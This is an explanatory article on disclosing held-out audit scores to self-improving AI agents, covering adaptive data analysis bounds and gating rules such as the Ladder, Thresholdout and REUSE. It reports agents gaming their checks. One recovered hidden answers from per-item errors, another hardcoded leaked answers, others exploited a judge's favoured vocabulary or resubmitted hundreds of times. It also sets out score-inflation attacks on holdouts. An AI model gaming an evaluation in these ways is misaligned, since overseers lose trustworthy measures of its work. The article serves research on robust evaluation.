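# Does revealing held-out audit scores to an optimising agent change what it optimises?

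## What an audit score is and what it means to reveal it

An optimising agent is an AI system that improves a program, a model or its own instructions by repeatedly proposing a change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the score improves. Because the agent works towards that score, the people who run it often want a second measurement on data it cannot see. This second measurement is an audit, and its result is the audit score. Telling the agent this score is called score disclosure. Disclosure might help the agent find real improvements, but it might also lead the agent to optimise for the audit score, which would then no longer serve as a check.

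### The loop and its parts

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small version of the loop that many people have since copied. An AI agent edits a single file, the training script for a small language model. It then trains the model for five minutes and reads one score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the score fell and discards it otherwise. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night.

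The in-loop metric is the number that the agent reads in every round. In *autoresearch* it already comes from held-out text, but this gives limited protection. After a hundred rounds, every line left in the script is there because of its score on that text, so the text has shaped the script even though the model never trained on it. Testing new candidates on the same data whose earlier results shaped them is called adaptive reuse. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), a study of agents that choose training data for language models, treats it as a general hazard of such searches because repeated optimisation can fit the feedback rather than the task.

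Karpathy's loop has no audit. Suppose a developer adds one and lets the agent run for fifty rounds. The developer puts a few thousand other documents on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and software there scores the newly trained model whenever the agent proposes to keep an edit. A rule, called the gate, compares that score with the current version's score and accepts or rejects the edit. The developer also sets aside a third collection of documents, the blind set, which no part of the loop reads until the run is over. The developer ultimately cares about deployment performance, which is how well the model does on the task and conditions that matter, but can usually only estimate it.

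Researchers combine these parts in different ways and give them different names. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had agents write programs that play Atari games and the tests for those programs. Their results are a good reason to want an audit. Without one, the final programs in 35 pairings of model and game all scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than a random player. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let an agent edit a training script and ask for feedback up to fifty times. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), one version of the agent rewrites another model's prompt.

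| | Guo and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop metric | score on the agent's own tests | validation score | results on training examples |
| Audit | hidden game runs | the same validation set | validation set |
| What the agent learns from the audit | accept or reject, in the main set-up | a number, or one bit | one overall accuracy |
| Blind set | further hidden runs with altered game dynamics | holdout set | test set |

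In that table, "validation" refers to two different roles, and in Bertran and colleagues' work the in-loop metric is also the audit. A paper's label for a dataset is therefore little guide to how well protected the data is, and it is better to check who reads the results and when.

### Levels of disclosure

At the lowest level of disclosure, the agent sees no audit results, though the developer can still tell it that an audit exists. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sort transcripts of Quran recitation by verse. The researchers told them about a held-out test set and warned that memorised answers would not transfer. In an earlier study, memorised answers had filled one agent's code, and this time there were none. But the researchers had also added the test set, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated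 the runs from one another, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the announcement.

The next level up is decision-only feedback, where the agent learns only whether its change was accepted. The meaning of this single bit varies: for Guo and colleagues, "accept" means that the new program did not do clearly worse than the current one on the audit, while for Bertran and colleagues, the bit means that the new model beat the best so far.

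With score disclosure, the agent receives the score itself, so it can tell a narrow failure from a large one and rank edits that got the same result from the gate. Some systems also return a separate sub-score for each aspect of quality.

Per-item results also show which cases failed, and sometimes by how much, which can be enough to recover the hidden answers. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) describes an example from the development of its benchmark of 134 day-long tasks. One task asked for predictions about the flow behind a cylinder, and the judge reported the absolute error on each hidden case. An agent treated those errors as equations and solved for the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used any physics scored 0.165.

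At the top level the agent has the items themselves, with or without their answers, or the code that computes the score. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran into this in their first study, where the failure report printed the correct verses for every recording the program got wrong. OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse identifiers into its code in each of three runs. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same instructions and the same report, wrote in none. (That leak concerned the in-loop data, as the first study had no audit.)

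At each level, the amount that can leak increases with the number of rounds and decreases with the size of the audit. Statistical theory gives limits on this amount.

### Who learns the result

Hiding the score from the agent closes only one of several channels. In the worked example above, the agent never sees an audit score, but each new edit starts from the version the gate kept because of its audit score. Over fifty rounds, the audit affects the script fifty times. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that overall scores in general still carry information into a system if they are repeatedly used to decide which candidate survives or when to stop. The blind set therefore has to be separate from the audit, however well the audit scores are hidden.

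The human developer is another channel through which test scores can affect the result. Askarbekuly and colleagues never showed their agents a test score, but afterwards they looked at the scores themselves, picked the best program and put it into production. They acknowledge that the test informed this choice, so that program's test score is no longer an independent estimate of how well it will do.

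An audit score does not change what an agent optimises if nobody acts on it. The *EdgeBench* software takes a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals, scores it with the hidden judge and stores the result for the researchers, where the agent cannot see it. These stored scores do not affect the run. However, the items used to compute them are not a blind set, because the agent can also submit work to the same judge and get feedback.

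### What "changes what it optimises" can mean

Reward hacking is one of two older ideas behind the worry about disclosure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* as optimisation that satisfies an imperfect stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal. Wahi reports a case in which a prompt edit made a system's explanations use an AI judge's favourite vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. An optimiser can exploit such a flaw without knowing it exists, by keeping whatever scores well.

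Goodhart's law is the broader claim that a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure once people or programs optimise for it. This can happen without cheating. A school that drills its pupils for an exam may teach the exam's topics well and neglect everything else.

Against that background, the claim that an audit score changed an agent's target can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

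The agent's work may overfit to the audit sample, so that it improves on the particular items in the audit but not on new items of the same kind. A sign of this is an audit score that rises from round to round while the score on a blind set from the same source stays flat. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, measures a similar gap by subtracting the improvement on test data from the improvement on the validation data that guided the agent. A positive gap suggests overfitting, but the two sets may differ in difficulty, so a gap that widens over the run is better evidence than a gap at the end.

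In an extreme case from the development of *EdgeBench*, the judge for a simulated walking robot at first used a single fixed episode, so the audit had a sample of one. One run scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over a hundred others. Repeated submissions can also produce a score well above typical performance. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, and submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484, so the best score mostly reflected luck. A gate that picks winners from a long list of noisy candidates also favours lucky results, though to a lesser degree, whether or not the agent sees a score.

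Overfitting to the audit's distribution is a different failure, in which the gains are real on the kind of item the audit uses but do not carry over to deployment. A blind set from the same source will not catch this, because its score rises too. Catching it requires measuring performance under deployment conditions. In one run on the game Breakout, reported by Guo and colleagues, the gate accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while deployment performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The agent had decision-only feedback, so hiding the scores did not prevent the error. Either a mismatch between audit and deployment or bad luck in a small audit would explain the result, and telling them apart would require fresh game runs under the audit's own conditions.

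If an AI judge scores certain phrases too highly, new items marked by the same judge will also show the false gain. Wahi therefore distinguishes independent inputs, which expose memorised cases, from independent evaluators, which expose tricks that work on only one judge.

Finally, an agent may pursue the audit score, deliberately aiming at the score and not at the task. Scores alone cannot establish this, because an agent that aims at the audit may also get better at the task, and a gate can produce overfitting even when the agent doesn't know an audit exists. The evidence has to come from what the agent does, such as putting lookup tables in its code, making edits that make sense only as a way to raise the audit score, or writing reasoning that judges changes by their effect on the audit when the in-loop metric supports different changes. Shao and colleagues ask an auditor to establish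 that the evaluation exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. They measure the overstatement as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. Disclosed scores call for the same kind of evidence, since an agent may see a score and not act on it. The cleanest test is to run the same agent with the same gate twice, once with the scores visible and once without. Guo and colleagues included such a comparison.

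An agent can see a score without optimising for it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one agent had validation results for 16 candidate prompts but submitted a new prompt that it had never validated, because it had concluded that some earlier additions helped on the training examples and hurt elsewhere. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the test set, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The researchers had told the agent to choose by reasoning over the whole history, so the example shows that an agent can behave this way when asked to.

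### The case for showing scores and the case against

The argument for disclosure is that an agent needs to see its audit scores to improve them. In the Breakout run described above, the gate went on to reject 19 candidates in a row. Their audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, far below the current program's, but the agent was told only "reject", so it couldn't tell whether it was getting closer.

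In several experiments, richer feedback sped up the search or improved its result. In *optimize_anything* (2026), a system that improves prompts and code, adding sub-scores let the search reach a validation score of 0.80 in 100 trials, compared with about 600 when it saw only a single overall score. The final test score rose from 82.5 to 86.32. In *JET* (2026), which evolves agent programs under the guidance of an AI judge, adding written diagnostics to a bare number raised the average reward from 0.6579 to 0.6984 on the tasks used for adaptation and from 0.6608 to 0.6869 on separate tasks, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Richer feedback does not always help. *MoMHa* (2026), a system that tunes the software around a language model, reached 41.0% accuracy with scores only and 57.0% with full records of each example, but 34.9% with scores and plain-language summaries.

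All three comparisons concern feedback on data the agent is supposed to learn from. They support a generous in-loop metric, which a developer can provide without revealing audit scores. The argument that does bear on the audit is about how to use a limited number of evaluations. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) points out that evaluations on a separate validation set help to choose among candidates but do nothing to improve the next one. With a limit of 1,500 evaluations, a rival method that checked each promising candidate on 100 to 200 examples fully checked only 7 to 13 candidates. Their own system drops the validation set and outperformed two rivals on three of four benchmarks. They still kept an untouched test set as the blind set, so they gave up only the gate's data.

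One argument against disclosure is that a number returned every round can become a new target, which is why Guo and colleagues return a single bit. Li and colleagues had a similar concern, so their agent sees one overall validation accuracy, but the software blocks it from reading the detailed logs. When they gave the agent access to the logs, its result on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 52% to around 50%, which they attribute to overfitting. The test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the drop is about three answers in 150, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The agent also saw the overall accuracy in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether hiding that number too would have helped or hurt.

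## How much information repeated scores leak in theory

An audit score reflects both how good a program is and which items happened to be in the audit. One score reveals very little about those items, but a long series of scores for slightly different programs can reveal a lot. Statisticians have studied this problem since 2014 as adaptive data analysis. Their results apply to both score disclosure and decision-only feedback, because the information each reveals can be measured in bits.

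### Why a score is safe once

Suppose an audit has n items, picked at random from a large population of possible items, and a program passes or fails each one. The program's true accuracy is the share of the whole population that it would pass, and its audit accuracy is the share of the n items that it does pass. If the developer fixed the program before picking the items, each item is an independent trial. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits the chance that the two accuracies differ by more than ε:

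P(error > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 items, the error stays below 1.4 percentage points with 95% probability.

Testing many programs adds little error if the developer fixed all of them beforehand. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k scores is off by more than ε is no larger than the sum of the k separate chances, so the bound for a single score is multiplied by k. For 1,000 programs and 10,000 items, all the scores are within 2.3 points of the truth, again with 95% probability. The error grows only as √(log k / n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the union bound correction also covers testing many programs and reporting only the best.

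The classic holdout guarantee does not cover adaptive reuse. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), it no longer applies once a team changes its model in response to a score, because the new model then depends on the held-out data.

### A thousand random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that inflates a score without learning anything about the task. The hidden answers are n coin flips, so no method can truly do better than 50%. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses, looks at the scores, and combines the lists into one final submission. In the original version, the attacker discards the lists that scored below half. In a slightly stronger variant, the attacker instead reverses every answer in those lists, since a list that is 49.6% correct becomes 50.4% correct.

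With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the variant goes as follows:

1. The attacker submits 1,000 random lists. Their scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.5 points. On average a score is 0.4 points away from 50%, in one direction or the other.
2. The attacker reverses every list that scored below 50%. The lists now average 50.4% on the audit.
3. For each item, the attacker takes a majority vote. On average 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, four more than half. The number of right votes varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 15.8, so the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the halfway mark.
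4. A normally distributed quantity whose mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above a threshold exceeds it about 60% of the time. The majority is therefore right on about 60% of the audit items.

On new coin flips the same method gets 50%, so the reported score is ten points too high. Discarding the bad lists instead gives a reported score of about 57%. The first 1,000 scores were valid, and the best single list among them would typically score only 51.6%. Only the last submission depended on earlier scores, so one adaptive step was enough to produce the false gain. In general, the false gain is roughly √(k/n)/π for k submissions scored on n flips, so four times as many submissions double it.

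The attacker needs only one bit about each list, whether it scored above 50%, so an audit that returned "pass" or "fail" against that fixed mark would support the attack just as well as one that returned the number. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) improves the attack by giving more weight to lists whose scores were further from chance, which does require the number. In the example, weighting raises the final score from about 60% to about 62%, so most of the increase over chance comes from the pass/fail bits. A gate that compares each list with the best so far reveals much less, because random lists soon stop beating the record, and Blum and Hardt based their leaderboard rule on this.

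Coarser scores also give little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain still grows as √(k/n) when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point in this example.

Ordinary development can have the same structure as the coin-flip strategy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares that strategy to selective ensembling, in which a developer combines the models that did well on held-out data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with an analyst who has no bad intentions. She has n records with d attributes each, all pure noise. She checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then builds a model that adds up the attributes with matching signs. The model's true value is zero, but its expected value on the data is √(2d/(πn)). With 1,000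 attributes and 10,000 records, that is 0.25, about 25 times the ordinary sampling error of 0.01. An agent could make the same mistake by trying a thousand useless edits separately and then combining all those that raised the score slightly.

### Counting the possible histories

We can put an upper limit on what any strategy, including the random-guess attack, can achieve by counting the different things the feedback could have led the agent to do. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in 2015, and Blum and Hardt used it to analyse their leaderboard.

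Imagine writing down the agent's complete plan before anyone picks the audit items: which program it tries first, what it tries next if the gate accepts, what it tries next if the gate rejects, and so on. If the agent makes random choices, fix the random numbers in advance as well. The plan is then a tree that branches wherever the feedback could differ. If the feedback over the whole run amounts to B bits, the tree has at most 2^B endings, each with one final program. Every one of those programs was on paper before the audit existed, so the bound for fixed programs applies, with 2^B in place of k:

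P(error of the final program > ε) ≤ 2 · 2^B · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1−δ, the final program's audit score is within ε of its true accuracy. This holds whether the agent is careless, lucky or deliberately attacking the audit.

For an audit of 2,000 items and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these ceilings:

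| Feedback over the whole run | Bits | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 accept/reject decisions | 10 | 5.2 |
| 50 accept/reject decisions | 50 | 9.8 |
| 10 scores to three decimals | about 100 | 13.5 |
| 50 scores to three decimals | about 500 | about 30 |
| One report of which items passed | up to 2,000 | 59 |

A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals can take 1,001 values, so it carries just under ten bits. Ten scores carry about ten times as much information as ten decisions, but the ceiling is only 2.6 times as high because the bits are under a square root. For the same reason, dropping the third decimal only lowers the ceiling for ten scores from 13.5 to about 11 points. Disclosing ten three-decimal scores while keeping the 5.2-point ceiling would require an audit of about 13,700 items. The ceiling in the last row is so high that it guarantees almost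 nothing, which is consistent with the danger of disclosing per-item results.

B must count every bit that reaches the next candidate, including bits that arrive through the gate's choice of version or through the developer. Hiding scores from the agent lowers the ceiling only to the extent that it reduces this total.

These figures are worst-case ceilings, and ten disclosed scores would typically inflate the result by less than 13.5 points. To get near that figure, an agent would have to turn almost every bit it received into knowledge about the quirks of these 2,000 items, and an agent trying out reasonable edits has no reason to do that. Still, the simple attack can reach about half the ceiling. In the random-guess example, with 1,000 bits and 10,000 items, it gains 10 points and the ceiling is 18.7. With 50 pass/fail answers on 2,000 items, it would gain about 5 points and the ceiling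 is 9.8.

A gate that accepts few changes can lower the ceiling further. If it may accept at most five changes in 50 rounds, there are about 2.4 million possible histories (21 bits) instead of 2^50, and the ceiling falls from 9.8 to 6.8 points. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule relies on this kind of reduction, as does the noisy version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017).

The type of task also affects how much scores leak. Coin-flip labels are the easiest to guess, because a wrong answer reveals the right one. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m possible answers per item, and no prior knowledge of which is right, an attacker needs at least about m/2 times as many submissions to get the same false gain. They also tested their attacks on ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories. An attacker there can start from a model that is about 75% accurate and guess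 only between the model's top two labels for each image. Even so, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, whereas the coin-flip formula gives about 10 for the same number of submissions and items. Studies of real competitions, such as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also tend to find less overfitting than the theory allows.

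### How many questions one dataset can answer

The counting bound takes the amount of feedback as given. Researchers have also studied the reverse problem of how many adaptive questions can be answered from a dataset of n items before the answers become unreliable. In this literature, a question, or statistical query, is a request for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. A program's accuracy is one such average. An answer is valid if it is close to the population average, regardless of how well it matches the n items.

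When the analyst fixes all the questions beforehand, plain averages on the sample can accurately answer exponentially many questions in n. Dwork and colleagues observe in their 2014 paper that with adaptive questions, the same method fails after a number roughly proportional to n. By then, an analyst can have reconstructed nearly the whole dataset and can use the reconstructed items to construct another question whose sample average is far from the true answer. The *EdgeBench* agent that solved for its judge's hidden answers did something similar, though it had the error on every case.

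Dwork and colleagues then showed that adding random noise to the answers restores most of the accuracy lost when questions are adaptive. Their method uses techniques from differential privacy, which requires that changing any single item in the data barely alters the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about the particular items in the sample. In principle, such a method can answer nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but its computing time is exponential in the number of attributes per item. A fast method, which adds independent noise to each answer, can answer about n² questions from a sample of n items.

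A developer running an audit can therefore show a noisy score instead of showing the exact score or hiding it. With the right amount of noise, this can be safer than showing the exact score. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues covers two ways of limiting a leak, keeping feedback short and keeping it private, and shows that neither implies the other. For example, a single bit about one item is short but not private, while a long noisy answer can be private. The paper uses a common measure for both, based on how much an output reveals about the dataset, so a developer can combine them in one run and still have a guaranteed limit on the leak.

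Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that such improvements have a limit. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), no computationally efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions. Their proof constructs an analyst who extracts the sample one item at a time. In each round, the analyst asks roughly n² questions based on a fingerprinting code, a tool that cryptographers invented for watermarking digital content. If the answers are accurate, they reveal one of the items. The analyst excludes that item from later questions and repeats this until too few items are left to give valid answers. When the data have very many attributes, even unlimited computing power does not help. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive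 Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit for efficient methods to about n², which matches what the simple noisy method achieves.

These hardness results matter little for a typical audit. For 2,000 items, n² is four million questions, and the proofs assume an analyst who knows the true population and designs questions to make the answers inaccurate. Under the plain method, the √(k/n) growth in error becomes a problem long before an audited agent has asked that many questions.

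The positive results are also of limited use at this scale, because they describe how the required data grow but leave out constants that can be very large. One of the 2014 theorems shows that an efficient method can answer exponentially many questions if they come in a limited number of rounds, with each round's questions depending only on the results of earlier rounds. That would suit an agent that tests many candidates in each round. But with the constants in the published algorithm, getting answers within five points, with a 5% chance of failure for each answer, would take about 2.5 million items per round. For an audit of a few thousand items, the counting bound is much more practical.

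### What an accurate score leaves out

All these theorems compare the audit score with the program's average score on the population the audit items came from. If that population differs from deployment conditions, even a perfectly estimated score can reward the wrong changes.

Suppose a small language model is audited on news articles but will mostly process contracts in use. An edit that helps with news and hurts with contracts improves the model's true average on news, so the gate accepts it. If the audit contained ten million news articles, the gate would accept the edit with more confidence. This is overfitting to the audit's distribution, and none of the ceilings above applies to it. Adding noise does not prevent it either, because noise hides the quirks of individual items but leaves a real trend visible. A very precise score could make things worse, because the gate could then detect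 smaller gains on news and accept more edits that hurt performance on contracts.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the gap between a score and the wider claims people base on it as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. More items from the same source cannot settle that question.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a case without sampling error in which the audit score rises in every round while true performance falls. The example has ten tasks and an audit with a time limit. The starting program solves all ten tasks but takes too long on each, so its audit score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast on one task and makes it give up on another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its audit score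 has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that compares audit scores would accept every update, even if it returned only "accept" or "reject" and even if the agent was not trying to raise its audit score.

They recommend keeping the short time limit for everyday rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. This works in their example because the designer knows that the audit misses slow answers. With the news articles, somebody would first have to notice that contracts were missing.

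### When the proposer can use the gate's decisions

Moser and colleagues also prove that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. The result assumes that candidates can be arbitrary programs whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision. The proof uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is wrong.

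Randomising the gate's decisions does not restore the guarantee if its chance of error must stay below one third for every candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret does not restore it either, because the troublesome candidate still exists. Secrecy does defend against a proposer that has no access to the code, since that proposer cannot build the candidate directly. Moser and colleagues add that this defence weakens with use, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Decision-only feedback therefore also leaks information in this setting, although the theorem gives no estimate of how quickly an agent could exploit it.

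The result concerns the worst case over all possible programs and does not show that any particular gate is unreliable. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate judging one candidate at a time, the result is close to a classical theorem on the limits of computation. Real loops also have time limits and a finite number of proposals. They prove that under these restrictions a gate can test every candidate and find an improvement whenever one exists, but only as measured by the time-limited score. The ten-task example meets the same restrictions, yet its gate approves five updates in a row that each make the program worse.

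## Audit rules that limit feedback and how they perform

The counting bound limits the error of an audit score for a given amount of feedback, so a developer can protect an audit by choosing a rule that gives little feedback. Two such rules from 2015, Thresholdout and the Ladder, still disclose some scores. REUSE, from 2026, returns only decisions and also requires stronger evidence before it accepts a change.

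### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, also known as the reusable holdout, for an analyst whose own scores are usually about right. The analyst can study one dataset, the training set, without restriction. Software guards a second one, the holdout, which plays the part of the audit. When the analyst asks how well a program does on average, the software takes these steps:

1. It computes the program's average score on both sets.
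2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

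This is partial disclosure, because the analyst gets a blurred audit score only when the training score was misleading. An analyst who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions. That number grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated training and holdout sets of 10,000 records each, with 10,000 attributes per record and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the rule's tolerance of the true 50%.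 In another test, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

For small audits, the experiment is better evidence than the theorem behind it. The theorem's guarantee requires about 51 million holdout items for 50 answers, each within five points of the truth, with at most ten corrections and 95% confidence overall. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and said the theorem's values were not meant for direct use. But their simulated analyst followed one fixed procedure, and an agent that looks for weaknesses in the rule might do more damage.

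Thresholdout is also a poor fit for audits that deliberately use a different kind of item. It treats any disagreement between the two sets as a sign of overfitting, which makes sense if both came from the same source. If they didn't, their averages may differ as early as the first round, and Thresholdout will use its budget on differences unrelated to overfitting.

The same paper contains a simpler rule, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program's accuracy is at least 80%. It caps the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, which keeps the counting bound low. REUSE later applied the same idea to self-improving agents.

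### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. They reasoned that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say one point. If a new submission beats the current record by more than the step, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old record, so a participant who just misses the record sees the same score as one who misses it by 30 points.

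A score between 0 and 100% can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, which caps the number of disclosed scores however many submissions arrive. For an audit of 2,000 items and a step of ten points, counting the possible histories gives a maximum error of about 25 points after 50 submissions and about 33 points after a million. Both guarantees are weak, but the stated maximum grows by only about 8 points when the number of submissions grows 20,000-fold. If the leaderboard gave exact scores, an attacker could recover all 2,000 answers in about 2,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time.

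For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a statistical test. A submission sets a new record if its improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item differences, a fairly lenient standard. They tested this version against the random-guess attack on 4,000 coin-flip labels. The ordinary leaderboard's score soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's rose only about as much as expected from picking the luckiest random submission, because so few submissions set a record.

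Hardt later added random noise to both the comparison and the published score. In theory, halving the error takes about eight times as many items with the original Ladder and between five and six times as many with the noisy version. Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can beat the original rate if the scores it publishes stay close to the actual audit scores, so slightly wrong scores can protect an audit better than accurate ones.

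Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real Kaggle competition through the Ladder. The rankings barely changed. In the top ten of the final ranking, sixth and eighth place swapped, and on the public leaderboard only places five to seven changed. The Ladder can evidently rank real entries fairly. The replay cannot show how the teams would have behaved with less feedback, because they prepared their entries while seeing ordinary scores. Blum and Hardt left open whether the rule would encourage better submissions. Bertran and colleagues have since given research agents a one-bit version of the Ladder that withholds the score.

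### How REUSE counts histories

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed REUSE, a gate for agents that propose several candidates per round. REUSE compares each candidate with the current program on a fixed audit and reports only which candidate it accepted, if any. They call an acceptance a promotion, and a promotion is false if the candidate brings no real improvement on the population the audit items came from. With probability 95%, REUSE makes no false promotions during the run.

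The gate uses a paired sign test. It ignores the items that both programs pass or both fail, and counts how many of the rest the candidate wins. Suppose the two programs differ on 200 of 2,000 items. If the candidate is no better than the current program, its chance of winning each of those items is at most one half. The p-value is the probability that 200 tosses of a fair coin give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. For a single test at the usual 5% level, 113 wins would be enough.

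A run contains many tests, and earlier decisions shape the later candidates. REUSE therefore divides the permitted 5% among all the tests that could occur under any history of decisions. In round t, after p promotions, with K candidates per round, each candidate gets the share

δ(t,p) = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

Here α = 0.05 is the total error budget. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) spread it over the rounds, and the weights v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) spread it over the possible numbers of promotions. Each set of weights adds up to 1. C(t−1, p) counts the ways to choose which earlier rounds had a promotion, and K^p counts the ways to choose the winners in those rounds. One more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round.

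For example, with K = 8 in round 10 after two promotions, the weights are 1/110 and 1/12, there are 36 ways to place two promotions in nine rounds, and 8³ is 512. The share is 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues gave half of each share to the sign test, so the candidate would need 143 wins out of 200, a net gain of 4.3 points on the audit. In the first round, 123 wins would have been enough.

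The method works for the same reason as the counting bound. Each test is an ordinary, valid test under any fixed history of decisions, and the chances of error over all possible tests add up to at most 5%. If the agent also saw scores, there would be far more possible histories. Sun and colleagues suggest that a future version could count rounded scores too, but every extra possible answer would reduce each test's share of the 5% and make real improvements harder to accept.

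The other half of each share is used to calculate a lower limit on how much the accepted change improved the program. The developer can add up these limits to get a guaranteed minimum improvement for the whole run. The agent never sees this total. A second method compares the final program directly with the first program. In the experiment described below, it guaranteed an average gain of 3.10 points with a 2,000-item audit, when the actual gain was 7.02.

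Because the shares fall, REUSE requires more evidence as promotions accumulate. Sun and colleagues show why some increase is necessary even when the agent sees only decisions. They construct an agent that has access to the gate's thresholds and gives each candidate a worthless quirk, which raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, with no average effect over the population. The agent adds a tiny real improvement, chosen so that the gate will accept the candidate only if the quirk raises its audit score. These promotions are all genuine, but each also reveals a quirk that raises the audit score. Finally, the agent puts all the successful quirks into a candidate with no real improvement, and a gate whose threshold has grown too slowly accepts it.

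This is a decision-only version of the random-guess attack. The proof covers a class of gates that, strictly speaking, excludes the sign test, but REUSE's requirements grow at about the rate needed for the proof.

### What the REUSE experiment compared

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model from 2024, proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier. The researchers ran each method 30 times with an audit of 2,000 examples and 30 times with an audit of 10,000. The agent always had full feedback from 20,000 development examples as well. The researchers measured the true gains on a blind set of 50,000 examples.

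They compared REUSE with seven other gates. Five of those accepted any candidate with a positive gain on the audit. The simplest, best-of-K, took the candidate with the largest gain. PACE-style and Bonferroni-style gates used significance tests, with the Bonferroni version dividing 5% equally among the 1,600 possible tests in a run. These were the results for four of the gates with the 2,000-example audit:

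| Gate | Agent saw audit scores | Standard for acceptance | False promotions / all promotions | True gain, points | Optimism gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | yes | any gain | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| PACE-style | yes | 5% level for each test | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni-style | yes | 5% divided by 1,600 | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | no | 5% divided over histories | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

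The optimism gap is the final program's gain on the audit minus its gain on the blind set, so it measures how much the audit overstated the gain.

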